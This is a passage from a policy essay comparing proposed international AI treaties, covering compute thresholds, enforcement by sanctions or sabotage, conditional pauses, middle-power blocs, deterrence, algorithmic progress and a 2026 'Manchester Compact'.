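The veto also lets the United States and China block inspections of their own suspected secret sites, because these inspections require consensus on the Council. Each country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to investigate the other's sites. Routine monitoring of declared sites does not require this consensus.

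### What a state faces if it refuses

If the United States or China refuses, the one that stops bears the whole burden of restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the two countries agreed to stop but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would probably reach the frontier after a couple of years.

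If both join and a third capable state stays out, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, including the processors in modern phones. Staying out would therefore hurt a state economically even if it cares little about frontier AI. These restrictions go much further than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

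A member country may own and run AI chips under supervision and buy more from other members. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member country, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also block this.

Refusing to sell new chips does little to stop a state that already has plenty. With 100,000 H100s, a holdout could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. The draft allows "Protective Actions" in such cases. Members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to announce its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

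That promise does not bind the state under attack, which never signed. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers armed attacks, and a training run is not obviously one. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, has faced sanctions and kept its programme. The threat of force is therefore believable against a small state with a few data centres, but much less so against a nuclear power.

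A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it can be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. Because these terms make leaving unattractive, they also make signing a much bigger decision. They also depend on the departing state's cooperation, since a state that intends to race can refuse to give up its chips and use the notice period to train.

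### A treaty that waits for a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, proposes a treaty that would stop development only if a danger appears. Its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes the trigger as getting "too close to loss of control". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the procedure, in which government AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and test every model above it at intervals during training. If they found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state where it was being developed would have to make sure that work on it stopped. The rules would cover both military and civilian models.

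Under this design, a government that doubts the danger should accept a smaller payment for its promise to pause, because it doesn't expect to have to keep it. In the four-developer example, the sceptic needed a payment of more than 2.5 to give up racing immediately. If it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the institutes will ever order a pause, it should accept a little over 0.25, plus the cost of the tests.

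The dispute then comes later, when a pause would cost the most. The institutes have to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, yet states must impose a pause once the institutes determine that it does. Scholefield and colleagues don't say what happens if the institutes are unsure, as Anthropic was for months about biological weapons. Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Few large models might pass if developers had to prove safety, but if the institutes had to prove danger, they might do so only after training had ended.

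It also matters which country's institute decides. Scholefield and colleagues want an international network with the authority to pause development. But they cite a warning that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. An American institute might then decide whether to stop OpenAI, and a Chinese one whether to stop DeepSeek. Each would face pressure at home to find its own country's model safe. If each institute could instead stop the other country's models, both governments would fear that the other would use this power for advantage. As a compromise, the home institute could run the tests while foreign experts watched.

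Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty needs both the United States and China, but the terms they recommend include no penalty for staying out. If China refused to join, an American company would have to stop work on any model that failed its tests while Chinese companies carried on. They consider trade and the sharing of benefits the most promising inducements but include neither in the terms. An earlier proposal they review, by Robert Trager and others, would provide such a penalty. An international organisation would certify states that meet its standards, and to be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

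### A bloc of middle powers

Both designs fail if the United States or China stays out. To address this problem, Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle powers first form a bloc and then press the leading states to join.

Most middle powers have no frontier developer, so they would give up little by limiting their own training. Their losses would come from putting pressure on the leaders. Some could apply strong pressure by withholding chips or the equipment to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those chips. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, are among the few that make the fast memory AI chips require. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow the growth of computing power in both the United States and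 China.

The bloc might not dare to cut off supplies, however. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and all three suppliers earn a large part of their income from the industry they would be cutting off. The first to act alone would lose sales and invite retaliation. A minimum-participation clause that named the main suppliers would mean none of them had to act alone, but it would also let any one of them keep the bloc from starting.

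A supply ban would also take years to work, because American and Chinese developers already own millions of chips and could keep training on them until they wore out. If the ban failed, a middle power would have nothing stronger to turn to, since it can't credibly threaten to bomb an American data centre.

In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, as The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports. The United States and China did not endorse the idea. The appeal is weak evidence that these countries would form the kind of bloc Amadori and colleagues have in mind, because asking for rules is much easier than cutting off chips.

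### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe another approach, which does not depend on a treaty. They argue that a state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In principle, no state can stay outside this arrangement, because every state faces the same threat.

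The threat works only if a government would carry it out. Suppose a disaster caused by a rival's superintelligence would cost a country 1,000, and the government puts the chance of such a disaster at 10 per cent. If sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project, it is worth

0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50

to that government. It will attack if it expects retaliation to cost 30. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent values the attack at only 5 and will hold back. Sabotage that merely delayed the project by a few months would be worth less to both.

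A threat to attack to prevent a disaster is hard to believe from a leader like Trump, who has called the danger a hoax. But a government might also attack to stop a rival from dominating it, even if it thought the rival's AI would work perfectly. The threat that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe therefore rests on more than fear of extinction.

The main objection is that such attacks could start a war. Countries have not agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance, and Beijing may see one in a data centre that its American owner considers ordinary business. A government that fears acting too late has reason to strike early. A rival that expects this has reason to hide its chips or speed up its work, and hidden chips make any later agreement harder to check. Covert sabotage could also lead a country to mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and hit back. If a rival's lead comes from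 better algorithms, destroying one data centre may not remove it.

A defender of the strategy can reply that rivals will consider sabotage with or without written rules, so it is better to discuss it openly. Scher and colleagues make a similar case for putting Protective Actions in their treaty. Among members, written rules probably do make force less dangerous, because they set a threshold for using it, require a public explanation and limit when the attack must end. A state outside the treaty gets a clearer warning but has no say in the threshold.

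### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Whichever design members choose, a limit in FLOP covers less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold a year. If a model takes C operations today, an equally capable one takes

C ÷ 3ᵗ

after t years. A tenfold drop takes ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The table shows what this does to a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP on the day an agreement begins.

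| Years later | Compute needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After a little over four years, a training run that MIRI's draft would once have banned for exceeding its upper limit needs no approval, and its owner could complete it on unmonitored chips.

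Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. AI may now be speeding up the research. If it doubled the pace, a tenfold drop in the compute needed would take just over a year.

Draft treaties differ widely on how much training compute should bring a model under their rules. Miotti and Wasil set the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI set it at 10²⁵. That gap equals more than eight years of algorithmic progress, so the choice of threshold determines which models a treaty covers for most of a decade.

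Most drafts deal with the decline by letting someone lower the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would have members review it every year in Geneva, while other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the safety institutes. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it.

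A holdout gives up more by joining a treaty that lowers its compute limit over time than one that keeps the limit fixed. Suppose a state wants a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, ten times MIRI's limit, and better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year. Under a fixed limit, the state has to wait 2.1 years to train the model, a delay that a developer behind the frontier may tolerate. If members also cut the limit threefold each year, the state never gets the model. This is closer to a permanent ban, and a state that hopes to catch up will want much more in return for accepting it.

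A state that mainly fears its rivals has little reason to sign a treaty unless the limit can be lowered over time. Under a fixed limit, it would give up its own large training runs, and its rivals would still lawfully reach the same capability a few years later.

A state that would accept a treaty's present terms may refuse to join if it is unsure how they will be revised. Suppose it gains 3 from membership and loses 2 under the current limit. If it sees a one-in-three chance that others will tighten the limit until it loses 6, its expected loss is (2 × 2/3) + (6 × 1/3) = 3.3, which exceeds its gain, so it refuses. It could judge its losses in advance if the treaty included a published formula for lowering the limit, or a floor below which the limit could not fall without its consent. With progress at the usual rate, though, a floor of 10²³ FLOP would start to block further reductions after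 2.1 years. The state could also ask for a veto, but each extra veto makes it harder to respond to a sudden advance.

MIRI's draft is meant to avoid much of this by banning research that makes training cheaper. If the ban worked, the threshold could stay where it was. But a holdout might well prefer a falling limit, because the draft would require it to forbid some of its own computer science research, let American and Chinese officials interview its researchers, and perhaps admit auditors to some of its laboratories.

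### Useful AI, shared benefits and joint research

The drafts also try to make restraint less of a sacrifice by allowing useful AI. MIRI's draft would encourage research on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Its technical body could exempt training runs for safe uses like self-driving cars from the usual limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could also keep running their existing models.

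That last allowance favours the leaders. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep using them, while a state with no such model could not train one. India objected to the nuclear test ban on the same grounds. Open-weight models reduce this disadvantage, but the strongest models are usually private.

Waiting to sign a treaty has become riskier. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's finding about AI help at Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true. A treaty signed now would probably have to monitor what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder and more intrusive than checking for new training. The longer governments wait, the more they will have to accept in order to join.

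Several drafts offer joint research. Tolga Bilge's draft would let only an international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state far behind in AI would gain a share in research it could not afford alone. By Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, the race would also become safer. But a leading state would be sharing an advantage it now holds alone, and one theft from the laboratory could spread the model to everyone. The draft by Scholefield and colleagues gives such a laboratory no exemption.

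Sharing the benefits of AI has a similar weakness, because access to models, chips and training is most valuable to states with little AI of their own, whose refusal would rarely wreck a treaty. Benefit-sharing may still attract a leading state that wants customers. The United States, for example, could accept a duty to supply AI services to other members if its companies were paid for them. For domestic chip owners, Scher and colleagues suggest inducements such as buying their chips, or subsidising their electricity once the chips are in a monitored site.

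### Critics who doubt that any treaty would work

Some researchers think governments should not wait for a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe two such groups, led by Emma Klein and Huw Roberts, who point to competition between states, their different approaches to AI and the slowness of ratification. They would rather strengthen the existing summits, standards bodies and safety institutes, and they expect non-binding agreements to come first. Research on other treaties gives them some support, since treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and could be enforced. A promise to limit training would have neither advantage on its own, which is a good argument for attaching trade terms to it.

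Others worry more that a successful treaty would help governments control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse centralised chips and lists of AI researchers in this way. They answer that without a treaty, a few people at one company might end up controlling a superintelligence, which they consider far worse. This argument is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because people would live under surveillance for years without avoiding much danger. Limits on what inspectors may collect, and how long they may keep it, would reduce the harm whenever superintelligence arrives.

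The opposite objection is that MIRI's draft is too lenient. It leaves most of the world's AI chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement could begin a huge training run at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a run by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues kept the chips because people get so much use from them and because, in the team's view, monitoring can work. It would also be far harder to persuade a holdout to join a treaty that required countries to destroy their chips.

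### The call for a global pact

Political support for an international agreement grew in the autumn of 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron chaired a call on AI on 9 November. According to *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

On 30 November Burnham went further. He told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

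- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

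None of the four guardrails limits the size of a training run or penalises a country that stays out. This should make the compact easier to sign, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But terms that both countries accept may require little more than they already do, as was the case for Meta and Nvidia when they joined the White House accord.

The compact could still lead to a limit if governments treated it as a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour one for AI, advise listing the protocols at the start with dates for negotiating them, so that governments don't stop at the general text. Scher and colleagues also imagine a staged approach, in which the United States and China would first make joint declarations and set up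 secure channels, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate a cap. The incident channel the two countries announced in September fits the early part of that sequence.

Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when he spoke will take about a third of that by the summit. His government has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.
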